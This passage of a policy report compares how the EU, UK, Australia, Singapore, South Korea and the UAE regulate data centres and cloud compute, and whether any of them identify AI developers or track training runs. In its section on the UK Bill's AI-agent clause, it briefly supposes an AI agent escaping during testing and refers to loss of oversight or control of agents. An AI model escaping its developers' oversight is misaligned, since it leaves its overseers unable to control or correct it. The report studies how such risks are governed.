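The existing data would probably not be enough. The energy database can supply IT load, with gaps and errors, but the Commission would also need to know which chips are installed to convert megawatts to FLOPs. It could estimate this from sales figures or a voluntary survey, or collect it from the audit files if the law allowed that use. Even an accurate count would not show who was using the chips or for what.

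### No duty to identify customers or report training

The proposal does not require providers to identify their customers or report training runs. In Annex III, "customer" means a public body with a contract for the service, and the aim is to protect that body's data, which can include logs of who used the service and when. At levels 2 to 4, contracts should allow the provider to process this data only to deliver the service, so a provider might need a separate legal basis to search a public customer's logs for signs of AI training.

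The Act's powers to demand information would do little to identify developers. National authorities can question providers about suspected breaches of the Act, but serving an unidentified developer would not breach it. The Commission can ask cloud providers for information it needs to design the method for national risk assessments, but those assessments concern public bodies' use of the cloud.

The Commission would know about some training projects in advance because the EU would supply part of their computing time. Under Articles 8 and 9, it could recognise "frontier AI priority projects" in which at least three member states pool computing time. The EU would at least match their contribution, as far as its own capacity allowed. Applicants would presumably have to describe what they planned to train. A private developer using commercial accelerators would have no reason to apply.

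The Commission could amend the assurance criteria later without a new law. It might add customer identification, arguing that a ministry is safer if its cloud provider knows who else is renting machines in the same data centre. But the requirement would bind only providers that want recognition, and opponents could object that such a large change needs legislation approved by Parliament and the Council.

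### Positions and timetable

European data-centre operators would benefit from the faster permits. Their association, EUDCA (2026), welcomed the proposal as an important step towards meeting Europe's need for computing capacity. Many European cloud companies want strict ownership rules, as their campaign over EUCS showed, and would gain from a public-sector market with fewer American competitors.

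US providers would lose most from a strict reading of level 3. Several have set up European versions of their services with local staff and separate management. The Commission says these do not solve the problem of foreign law, although according to Mondaq some could reach level 2 or possibly level 3. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* describes the opposing risk that public bodies end up with certified providers that cannot handle serious AI work. It cites the research centre ICLE's view that a broader definition of sovereignty could admit joint ventures with US firms.

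The proposal partly allows for this, since a note in Annex III lets joint ventures with foreign companies qualify. Bleu, a French company owned by Orange and Capgemini that sells Microsoft's cloud software, might therefore reach level 3. It would struggle to reach level 4 because Microsoft's control over the software would count against it.

In December 2025, member states asked for common criteria for sovereign clouds, including protection from the effects of foreign laws. They did not specify how strict the criteria should be, the issue that had divided them over EUCS. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have announced a joint position on the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) predicts that the sovereignty rules will be a central point of dispute in their talks with Parliament.

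The two members leading the work in Parliament, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report in mid-November. They warned that the Commission's version could allow "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing", and called for accredited auditors and common EU assessments, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Their draft would also replace each country's choice of levels with a fixed EU list, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*.

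The draft report's largest change would affect private companies in critical sectors such as energy, transport and health. The Commission would let these companies choose whether to assess their cloud use, but could make assessments compulsory later. The draft report would require them to assess whether particular activities need level 2, 3 or 4. More providers would then need audits to keep their customers, and authorities would receive more asset registers. The amendment would still not require any provider to identify an AI developer.

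The draft report is not Parliament's final position. The EU aims to adopt the Act in late 2027, and most of it would apply a year after entry into force, so providers are unlikely to need recognition before late 2028.

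## United Kingdom: data centres as essential services

The United Kingdom is close to regulating data centres as essential services, alongside electricity, water and health care. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, operators of large sites would have to protect them, report serious incidents and give their details to Ofcom, the communications regulator. As of late November 2026, when MPs last voted on it, the Bill was still before Parliament. Unlike the EU's NIS2, which leaves out data centres that a company runs only for itself, the Bill covers the largest of these. Neither requires operators to verify who their customers are.

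### Consultation, designation and Bill

In December 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) opened a consultation on the security of the UK's data infrastructure. It proposed minimum security duties for companies that run data centres for others, and a regulator to enforce them. One chapter dealt with registration, since a regulator can't supervise companies it doesn't know about. Ordinary business statistics would not have helped much in finding these companies because, according to the House of Commons Library's *Data centres* (2026), data centres have no industrial classification of their own.

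The government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. Under the designation, officials watch for threats to the sector and help coordinate the response to an emergency, and operators get closer contact with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The designation places no legal duties on operators. The government's factsheet on data centres (2026) acknowledges that there are still no minimum requirements for their cybersecurity or resilience.

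Data centres in the five AI Growth Zones, which can support sites of more than 500 MW, will get faster grid connections and lower energy bills. Under the voluntary Data Centre Covenant of October 2026, "strategic" projects can get quicker access to the grid if they meet criteria such as environmental standards and investment in skills. Companies presumably have to describe their projects to get this help, so officials will learn of some large sites years before they open.

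The duties would come from the Bill, which amends the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018, the British version of the EU law that NIS2 replaced. Ministers introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025, the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, and a Lords committee was examining it in September (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2025).

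The Lords then sent the Bill back with amendments. On 24 November the Commons rejected amendment 108 by 260 votes to 98, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). When the two houses disagree, a bill passes between them until they agree on the same text. By early December there was no public sign of Royal Assent, the last step in making a law. Even after Royal Assent, ministers must make detailed regulations under the Act (secondary legislation) before the data-centre rules take effect, so operators are unlikely to have to notify Ofcom until well into 2027.

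### Two thresholds

The Bill covers data centres that serve others if their rated IT load, meaning the load in normal operation, is at least 1 MW. For enterprise data centres, which their owners use solely for their own computing, the threshold is at least 10 MW. The operator need not be a British company, but it must provide the service in the UK.

In April 2025 the government estimated that the 1 MW threshold would cover 182 of the country's 224 colocation sites, run by 64 operators. The factsheet says ten operators take 80% of the revenue and control two-thirds of live capacity. The Commons Library puts the country's total live capacity at about 2 GW.

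The sample customer's servers need about 5.2 MW, which falls between the two thresholds:

| Where the 4,096 accelerators are | Threshold | Covered? | Who notifies Ofcom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A colocation hall | 1 MW | Yes | The hall's operator |
| A cloud provider's own building | 1 MW, if the building counts as serving others | Probably | The cloud provider |
| The developer's own building | 10 MW | No, unless other equipment brings the site to 10 MW | Nobody |

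With the same hardware, a site just under 10 MW could hold about 7,800 accelerators. In 90 days they could perform roughly 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4. A company could therefore train a model with that much compute in its own British data centre without being covered, and newer chips would let it use more. The EU's energy database includes such data centres from 500 kW, a twentieth of the British threshold.

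The higher threshold makes sense for the Bill's own purpose. Gowling WLG, a law firm, explains that a failure at a smaller enterprise site is less likely to disrupt services that many people depend on. But the government's own example is awkward. In a heatwave in July 2022, two data centres serving an NHS trust failed and took down most of the clinical IT systems at three hospitals. A hospital trust's own data centre would hardly come near 10 MW. (NHS trusts do already have duties under the 2018 regulations as providers of health care.)

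Baroness Kidron, a member of the Lords, proposed a way round the size threshold. Her amendment, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would have covered a data centre of any size if Ofcom thought an incident there was likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. This test would more readily cover data centres that serve hospitals than those used by AI developers, because when a private training cluster fails, its owner loses time and money but few other people are affected.

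Data centres run by the intelligence agencies are exempt, and so are those that handle "secret" or "top secret" data for the government. A cluster training models for classified work could therefore stay off Ofcom's list regardless of its size.

### Cloud companies and double regulation

The NIS Regulations have covered cloud providers since 2018. The Information Commissioner, who also enforces data-protection law, regulates these providers. All except small firms must already register a name, an address and contact details. The Bill would add a second regulator for any provider that also runs its own data centres.

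Microsoft wants the Bill to exclude data centres that exist only to support another regulated digital service, so that a company doesn't answer twice for the same operations, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The complaint is reasonable as far as paperwork goes, since two regulators could each ask for a report on the same power failure. But the exclusion would also remove the big cloud companies' own data centres from Ofcom's list, and those are among the most likely places to find thousands of accelerators for rent. A single report sent to both regulators would solve Microsoft's problem and keep those data centres on the list.

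### What Ofcom would know

An operator above the threshold would have three months from its designation as an essential service to notify Ofcom. It would supply its name, address, contact details and nominated representatives, plus anything else needed to serve legal documents on it, and would later report significant changes. The factsheet does not list each site's address, exact load or chip type among these details, although notifying would show that the operator has at least one site above the threshold.

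Ministers could add categories of information through secondary legislation. This would be the easiest way to create a proper facility register, with megawatts and accelerator counts, because it would not need a new Act.

Ofcom could also send an operator an information notice, inspect its premises and interview its staff. These powers exist to check compliance with the security and reporting duties, so Ofcom couldn't use them simply to survey AI developers. But it would have a better reason than most regulators to ask about tenants, because the seriousness of an outage depends on which tenants it affects. It could reasonably ask which tenants take up most of a 40 MW site, and ten such requests could cover two-thirds of the country's live capacity. Ofcom would learn the companies' names and perhaps their contracted power, but not what they were computing.

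### Security duties and incident reports

Operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the systems their service relies on, and to limit the effect of incidents. These measures include back-up power and cooling as well as defences against hackers. A statutory code of practice would explain which measures are enough.

Operators would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and submit a fuller report within 72 hours. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) says that both the regulator and the NCSC must be notified. The deadlines match those for the first two stages of reporting under NIS2.

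For data centres, the reporting duty extends to near misses, meaning incidents that could have had a significant impact but did not. Secondary legislation will define "significant". An operator might have to report a cooling failure that engineers fixed just before the servers overheated.

Theft of an AI model is a harder case. Gowling WLG notes that the duties focus on the operator's own networks and systems. If hackers used the internet to break into the sample customer's machines in a colocation hall and copied the model, they might never touch the operator's systems, and the operator might not know. The last category of reportable incidents covers anything else with a significant impact in the UK, which could include the theft if the operator found out. If the customer had rented the machines from a cloud provider, the provider would have to consider its own duty to report.

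Operators may also have to notify affected customers promptly. This requires a working contact for each customer, but doesn't require verifying the customer's identity.

### Fines and ministerial directions

As introduced, the Bill set a maximum fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for serious breaches, and £10 million or 2% for lesser ones. Ofcom could add daily fines while a breach continued. These limits are in the same range as those in NIS2.

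Ministers would gain a separate power to order a regulator, or a company it supervises, to take specific and proportionate steps when a credible cyber threat endangered national security. Hunton's examples are monitoring systems more closely and separating high-risk networks from others. Under the original text, a company that disobeyed could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

A minister might use this power to order a data-centre operator to monitor or isolate a particular tenant, if that tenant was part of the threat. An order requiring every operator to list its AI customers would be much harder to justify, because the steps must be proportionate to an identified threat. India's CERT-In faces a looser test, since it can also order companies to supply information for preventive purposes.

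Ministers can withhold parts of a direction from Parliament on security grounds. In committee on 10 February 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether somebody in Parliament could scrutinise even the redacted directions, and the minister said yes. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records that Spencer raised the exchange again on a point of order two weeks later. Scrutiny matters more than usual here because a company under a secret direction can't easily complain in public.

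The government proposed 64 amendments in the Lords. Lord Holmes, quoted in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, says they would create a regime for high-risk vendors and let ministers set up a scheme that could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for clearance before signing. If that scheme covered data centres, officials could learn about a large purchase of accelerators before delivery, as Chinese officials can through China's cybersecurity review.

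### Ofcom and the ministry that no longer exists

Under the Bill, Ofcom would receive notices and reports, inspect sites and impose fines. DSIT would set policy, designate operators and write the code of practice.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, abolished DSIT in his first week. Responsibility for the Bill moved to the enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, moved to the Cabinet Office, and the unit that screens foreign investment for security risks moved to the business ministry, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes responsibility for technology as scattered across government.

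The change probably makes little legal difference, since British statutes usually give powers to "the Secretary of State" without saying which one. In practice, it separates the people who will oversee data centres from the people who understand AI training. For example, Ofcom might learn that a site had grown by 50 MW in a year, but the AI Security Institute would be best placed to guess why.

Some peers wanted fewer regulators. Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend new sectors for regulation, arguing that the Bill covers only 12 sectors and leaves out too much of the economy. The government rejected his proposal. On 16 November, the Lords' National Resilience Committee also called for a wider scope and said the government "appears complacent", as Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

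Foreign ownership was another complaint. In June the Commons voted by 255 to 77 against requiring a digital sovereignty strategy setting out how the government would deal with foreign interference and dependence on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that MPs also debated a proposal to review regulated bodies that foreign states own or control. The review would have counted the bodies' foreign state owners but not examined their customers.

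### The clause on AI agents

The Bill contained little about AI until 19 October 2026, when the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, in *Cyber security*, finds it too narrow, because the government can gather information only when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own). Miller, the technology chief of a company that monitors such agents, points out that a firm can't lose oversight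 it never had. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her.

Both readings can be right, since a power can apply to companies in any country and still be usable only after an incident. The need for an incident limits the power's use for getting information about training. A developer whose agent escaped during testing might have to explain what it was running. If a training run went smoothly, however large it was, the developer would not have to explain it and its compute provider would not be involved.

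Lord Clement-Jones proposed going further, with a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or somebody turned it into a weapon. The government replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". I think that reply dismisses the proposal too quickly. Officials could not switch off a model running in Texas, but they could order a British data centre to disconnect a cluster if they knew which one. Nothing in the Bill would routinely provide that information.

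### Proposals to identify customers or report training runs

As far as the public record shows, the government has not required compute providers to identify their customers or report training runs, and neither requirement is in the Bill. British proposals for AI regulation have mostly concerned developers.

In February 2024 the Conservative government suggested that binding rules might one day apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It discussed training compute as one way to identify these models, an approach the EU was then writing into the AI Act. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised in its first legislative programme to seek suitable legislation for companies developing the most powerful models. It has not introduced an AI bill since.

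Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, a private member's bill, would create an AI authority and require anyone training a model to give it a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they used. This would be a kind of training report, but it is aimed at copyright and does not mention FLOP or the company that rents out the chips. Few private members' bills become law without government support.

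Another peer, Lord Tarassenko, proposed amending the cybersecurity Bill to address statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, which has so far relied largely on developers' cooperation. With a legal right to information, the Institute could ask a developer about a training run, but only if it already knew the run existed.

The fullest proposal for compute providers is *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a University of Oxford paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues. It argues that cloud companies should act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. They would keep records on customers who rent large amounts of computing power, verify some of what those customers do, and help enforce the rules. The paper is not specific to Britain, and no British government has taken it up.

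British police and intelligence agencies already have some access to customer records. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can, with a judge's approval, order a telecommunications operator to keep communications data for up to 12 months. The Act defines operators broadly enough to include many cloud companies. The records can show who held an account and when they connected, but investigators can obtain them only for the Act's purposes, such as preventing crime or protecting national security.

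At the end of November 2026, Burnham told a committee of MPs that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement on keeping AI under human control, the proposed Manchester Compact. He also wants developers to disclose risks, report incidents promptly and let independent experts check how they manage those risks, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*.

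## Australia and other US partners: infrastructure registers and customer checks

Australia already has many of the rules that the United Kingdom is still putting through Parliament. Its government keeps a register of critical infrastructure that includes some data centres and cloud services, and their operators must report cyber incidents. Among other US partners, Singapore will license large facilities and cloud providers, South Korea regulates the developers of very large AI models, and the United Arab Emirates has promised checks on customers who use American chips there.

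### When Australia treats a data centre as critical

Australia's main law is the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, which dates from 2018 and has covered data storage and processing since its expansion in 2021–22. Under the current text, in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026), a data centre or cloud service is critical if it meets these conditions:

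- Its owner or operator sells data storage or processing commercially.
- It wholly or mainly serves a government body, or a company responsible for another critical asset, such as a bank or a power grid.
- The service relates to "business critical data", which includes personal information on at least 20,000 people and information needed to run a critical asset.
- The provider knows that it is using the asset in this way.

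A provider could avoid meeting the last condition by not asking about its customers' data, so the Act requires a company responsible for a critical asset to take reasonable steps to tell its provider that the provider is handling business critical data. The company has to describe its data but doesn't have to prove its identity.

Size is not part of the test. A building full of accelerators that served only companies like the sample customer would not be critical however much power it drew, but it would be if it mainly held a state health department's patient records. A developer's own data centre is normally not covered either, because the developer isn't selling a service. Colocation is less clear, since an operator that supplies only space and power could argue that it neither stores nor processes data.

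The minister can add assets by making rules or by a private declaration. To add one by rule, the minister must be satisfied that it is critical to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security. A cluster that trains models for the armed forces might qualify, but one that trains a commercial chatbot would be harder to justify.

### The 2024 amendments

In 2022 hackers stole data on millions of people from the telecom company Optus and the health insurer Medibank. The Australian government introduced a package of cybersecurity laws in October 2024, which Mallesons' *An omnibus cyber security and infrastructure package* summarises. One of them, the *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), expanded the definition of critical assets to include certain data storage systems.

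Such a system becomes part of a critical asset if the company responsible for the asset owns or operates the system, uses it in connection with the asset and keeps business critical data on it. There must also be a material risk that a hazard affecting the system would affect the main asset. If a bank used its own cluster to train a model on its customers' records, the cluster might become part of its critical banking asset. An AI company with no other critical assets would be unaffected.

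The amendments also let the government use its emergency powers in physical incidents as well as cyberattacks, and order a company to fix serious deficiencies in its risk-management programme.

### What goes on the register

Data storage and processing is among the classes of asset that must register, according to NGM's *CISC compliance*. (CISC is the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, which runs the register for the Department of Home Affairs.) The company responsible for the asset supplies:

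- the asset's location and the area it serves
- the name, address and home country of the responsible company and each operator
- the chief executive's name and citizenship
- a description of how each operator runs the asset, and of how certain data are kept

Owners must file separately if they hold at least 10% of the asset, alone or with associates, or if they hold less but can influence how it is run. They must describe their holding and any influence that comes with it, name everyone further up the chain who can influence or control them, and say whether people they appoint to the asset's governing body can directly access its networks. Lenders who hold an interest only as security for a loan are exempt.

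Australian officials can therefore learn a lot about who owns a cloud company, but the Act's list does not include the company's customers, its IT load or its accelerators. The minister could add items by rule, without a new Act.

Companies normally have six months to register an asset after it becomes critical, and they must report changes within 30 days. The maximum penalty for missing these deadlines is 50 penalty units, which is less than A$100,000 for a company.

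The register is not public. CISC's *Critical Infrastructure Asset Registration Form Guidance* (2025) says that everything companies file is protected information, and disclosing it without authority is an offence. Officials can share it with ministers responsible for matters such as national security, foreign investment and industry policy, and with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-intelligence agency. An AI policy team in the industry department could probably see an entry if it had a reason, but the entry would contain little about AI.

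### Twelve hours or 72

The operator of a critical asset has 12 hours to report a cyber incident that materially disrupts essential goods or services. It has 72 hours to report other incidents that affect the asset or are likely to affect it. Both periods start when the operator becomes aware of the incident. Reports go to the Australian Signals Directorate unless the rules name another body, and the operator can make the first report by phone and follow up in writing.

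The 72-hour reporting duty extends to breaches of the confidentiality of information stored in the asset. If hackers copied an AI model from a critical data centre's storage, the operator would have to report the theft after learning of it, even if every service kept running. The same theft from a data centre not covered by the Act would not trigger this duty.

### The power to intervene

| Power | When officials can use it | What they can do |
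| --- | --- | --- |
| Information notice | The information is relevant to a power or duty under the Act | Demand information or documents from an asset's owners or operators |
| Ministerial direction | There is a security risk, the intelligence agency ASIO has issued an adverse assessment, and ministers have tried to negotiate | Order the company to do something or stop doing it |
| Directions in a serious incident | The incident may seriously harm the country's stability, defence or security, and no other law offers a practical response | Demand information, or order a company to act if it can't or won't respond properly |
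| Intervention by ASD | The serious incident is a cyber incident, directions would not be enough, and the prime minister and defence minister agree | Access, copy or delete data, alter how computers work, or disconnect them |

If an incident affects a critical asset, the minister can also authorise use of the powers in the last two rows on other assets in the 11 sectors that the Act covers, one of which is data storage and processing. If somebody used a rented cluster to attack the electricity grid, for example, officials could order the cloud provider to disconnect the cluster even if its data centre was not on the register. If the provider refused, ASD might disconnect it. These powers resemble the "kill switch" that Lord Clement-Jones proposed in Britain, except that officials need a serious incident before they can use them. Officials would also have to find the cluster without help from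 the register.

The Act contains one form of continuous monitoring. The minister can declare a critical asset to be a "system of national significance", and officials can then require its operator to send ASD regular system information or install software that transmits it. Because the declarations are secret, outsiders can't tell whether any AI cluster is subject to this monitoring.

### A proposed threshold of 1 MW

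The cybersecurity academic Jill Slay delivered an independent review of the Act on 31 January 2026. The review recommended covering AI and hyperscale cloud services (those run by the largest providers) and extending incident reporting to all kinds of hazard, according to White & Case's *Review of the SOCI Act*. The government accepted the review's six recommendations in principle and published 21 proposed changes in July. *SoCI Act 2.0* (Bloch, Rountree and colleagues, 2026) calls these changes the biggest overhaul since the Act began.

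For data centres, the government would replace the test based on customers' data with one based on the provider. MinterEllison's *Doubling down* says whether a data centre is covered would depend on its rated IT load, with 1 MW as the starting point for discussion. Large cloud and hosting companies would be covered because of their scale and role. Maddocks lists two further routes, certification and designation by the minister.

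The change would matter more for AI than anything in the 2024 amendments. The threshold matches the British one for data centres that serve others. A commercial data centre housing the sample customer's 5.2 MW of servers would be well above it, whoever its customers were. Officials would then have a reasonably full list of large commercial sites and their owners, but still not of their tenants.

The government has also proposed raising the maximum penalty for defying a ministerial direction from 250 penalty units to 2,000, Cyber Daily reported. Submissions closed on 31 July, and no bill appears to have followed by early December. Stricter rules on risk-management programmes, which did not depend on this reform, are already in force, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Security of Critical Infrastructure*.

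### Singapore: licences for facilities and providers

Singapore amended its Cybersecurity Act in 2024 to let its Cyber Security Agency regulate major providers of "foundational digital infrastructure". According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Amendments to Cybersecurity Act 2018*, the agency would designate individual companies, starting with cloud and data-centre providers that serve many organisations, and would not designate smaller ones.

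Much of the 2024 law took effect on 31 October 2025, but this part did not (Hogan Lovells, *Provisions in Singapore's Cybersecurity (Amendment) Act came into force*). Jacob, Poon and Choo (2026) still described it as pending in *Cybersecurity 2026*, and no commencement date appears to have been made public since.

Singapore's Parliament went further on 7 October 2026, when it passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill, which creates two licences run by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The thresholds below come from *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), a statement from the digital ministry (MDDI).

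| | Security and resilience licence | Energy licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who needs it | Colocation and cloud data centres of at least 10 MW, and cloud providers with at least S$100 million ($78 million) a year in revenue from users in Singapore | Operators of data centres of at least 3 MW |
| Main duties | Manage security risks, plan for disasters, and report specified incidents and disruptions | Meet efficiency standards and record energy figures |
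| Data centre used only by its owner | Exempt | Apparently covered |
| Data centre with only the sample customer's 5.2 MW | Below the threshold | Covered |

The revenue test uses a three-year average and excludes revenue from users outside Singapore, so it could miss a specialist AI provider. A company that rented accelerators only to foreign developers might not need a licence as a cloud provider even if it earned far more than S$100 million, although the building housing them would need one if it reached 10 MW.

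The ministry cited power cuts, fires and cooling failures as reasons for the law. In October 2023, a cooling failure at one data centre disrupted two large banks' services and caused about 2.5 million payment and cash-machine transactions to fail. The new law would require operators to report such events. Public descriptions of the law don't mention any duty to identify customers or report what they compute.

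About two-thirds of Singapore's 70 or so data centres will need a licence. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* applies this figure to the security licence alone, but The Business Times' *Singapore tables Digital Infrastructure Bill following industry feedback, pledges to streamline implementation* applies it to the two licences combined. Companies will have six months to apply. The draft bill also covered major providers based abroad if they served users in Singapore, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MDDI and IMDA seek comments on draft Digital Infrastructure Bill*.

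The maximum penalty for most breaches is S$1 million or 10% of annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*. That is far more serious for a large provider than Australia's 50 penalty units. Some MPs worried that the rules would send investment to neighbouring countries. The government replied that land and power are scarce, so Singapore should get more value from the capacity it hosts.

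Singapore has a way to learn about planned AI capacity that most countries lack, because operators there compete for scarce permission to build. They make economic and green-energy commitments to win it, and the new law lets the government enforce these commitments as licence conditions. Officials could also ask applicants how much capacity they intend for AI, and an applicant that refuses may not get to build.

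Canada's Bill C-8 would impose cybersecurity duties on the operators of critical facilities and systems. The government introduced it in June 2025 and the House of Commons sent it to committee that October, but its current status is unclear.

### South Korea: a threshold for developers

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A decree under the Act sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, ten times the EU's figure. To qualify, an AI system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights.

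The company responsible for such a system, normally its developer, must assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It reports the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A company that only rents out the accelerators does not have to report anything.

The sample customer's run used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth of the 10^26 threshold. A developer with the same hardware would need about 32,000 accelerators, drawing 41 MW, to reach the threshold in 90 days. Korean officials reportedly believed at the start of 2026 that no existing model met all the conditions.

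Large foreign AI companies must appoint a representative in South Korea, who can submit the report for them. The maximum fine for ignoring an order to correct a breach is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford 32,000 accelerators, so the ministry depends mostly on such companies wanting to stay on good terms with it.

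### The United Arab Emirates: checks on customers

Of these commitments, only the UAE's concerns customers. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. They promised stronger know-your-customer checks to control access to the campus's computing power, which would be reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. The White House added that the UAE would bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States and protect American technology from diversion.

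The wording does not specify who counts as the customer. The campus's direct customers are cloud providers, and approving them reveals little about the developers who rent from them. The promise would have little effect unless an American cloud company in Abu Dhabi also checked its own customers, which US law does not yet require at home. The public summaries do not specify whether a provider must trace beneficial owners, how large a rental triggers a check or who keeps the records.

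These commitments appear to rest on the agreement between the two governments and on conditions in US export licences, not on any published Emirati law. Washington still has considerable leverage because it can refuse the next shipment. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements. That many chips could complete the sample customer's 90-day run in under a week.

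Little is known about how the checks work in practice, and neither government appears to have published the full agreement, the licence conditions or the number of customers refused. G42 must report to the US government, so American officials may know more about who uses the chips in Abu Dhabi than about who rents similar chips in Virginia.

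## Proposals for common provider rules in international AI agreements

A developer that a compute provider turns away in one country can usually rent accelerators in another, since it uses them over the internet and the largest cloud companies have data centres in many countries. Businesses already relocate over requirements milder than a refusal of service. VPN companies took their servers out of India to avoid keeping customer records, and Russian hosts, which had revenue to lose, predicted that they would lose up to 35% of their customers under stricter identity checks.

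Since 2023, researchers have proposed several sets of common rules for compute providers. Some would make providers check who their customers are, while others would have inspectors monitor the chips regardless of who rents them. As far as the public record shows, no international agreement yet requires either.

### Identity checks for the largest customers

Egan and Heim wrote their 2023 proposal for the US government and hoped that other countries would adopt matching rules. Providers would run full identity checks on any customer whose use reached a threshold, which they suggested setting at the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models at the time. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the sample customer, who uses 1.3 × 10^25, would stay below the threshold but trigger the first of two early warnings on day 71. The warnings are set at 50% and 80% of the threshold.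 Egan and Heim expected few customers to stop between the warnings and the threshold, because most use either far less computing power or far more.

The checks resemble those of a careful bank. The provider would collect the company's incorporation papers, the names of its directors, and the nationality, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner. It would compare these with government registries. It would also ask what the computing power was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it, which would help with resellers. Afterwards it would watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose, for example if a customer that had promised to run a finished model seemed to be training a new one. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

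Most of this information would stay with the provider. The US Commerce Department would receive a report only if a customer matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because it was on a sanctions list, had strong links to a country of concern, would not explain its funding or asked for much more computing power than today's leading models need. A well-known developer training a model of ordinary size for its time would therefore not be reported, whereas the department's 2024 proposal would have covered large training runs by foreign customers.

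If a customer broke the rules, the government could order the provider to stop serving it. Providers that skipped the checks would face fines large enough to deter them, and employees could earn rewards for reporting them. Egan and Heim would begin the international effort with European countries and Japan, which have many data centres or powerful supercomputers. They preferred persuasion, but would threaten to withhold American chips if it failed.

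### Providers that verify and enforce

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers protect customers' models from theft, keep records, verify some of what customers do and help enforce the rules. As an example, the paper uses the threshold of 10^26 operations from the 2023 US executive order. It estimates that reaching that threshold would take about 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days. This looks too high, because about 38,000 would be enough at the 34% utilisation the paper assumes.

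A provider can estimate a customer's total computing use from billing records, then narrow the estimate with measurements from the machines, such as counts of operations, power draw and traffic between servers. These measurements also help distinguish training from inference, but they can't show what data the customer used or whether it tested the model for safety. Confidential computing might one day let customers prove such facts without revealing their code, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested it for this purpose.

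Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could keep most measurements to themselves and report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For customers in allied countries, the report could go to the customer's own government, which would then share some of it with the United States. This would ease a legal problem, because the EU's top court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, and a demand for reports on European customers could be challenged there too.

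Governments would need new laws before providers could enforce the rules. A provider might then pause a training run that exceeded its approved compute total, or refuse a developer without a licence. Providers would face spot checks and perhaps need licences themselves. The rules would also cover companies that train on their own chips. These companies need closer scrutiny because the same firm is both provider and developer, and it gains from a false report.

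The paper calls all this a conceptual model and leaves most of the international law to later research.

### A treaty that registers chips

The most detailed proposal is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want states to halt work towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task until somebody can build it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Its limits are much lower than those in the other proposals because its purpose is to stop large training runs, while the others mainly try to make them visible:

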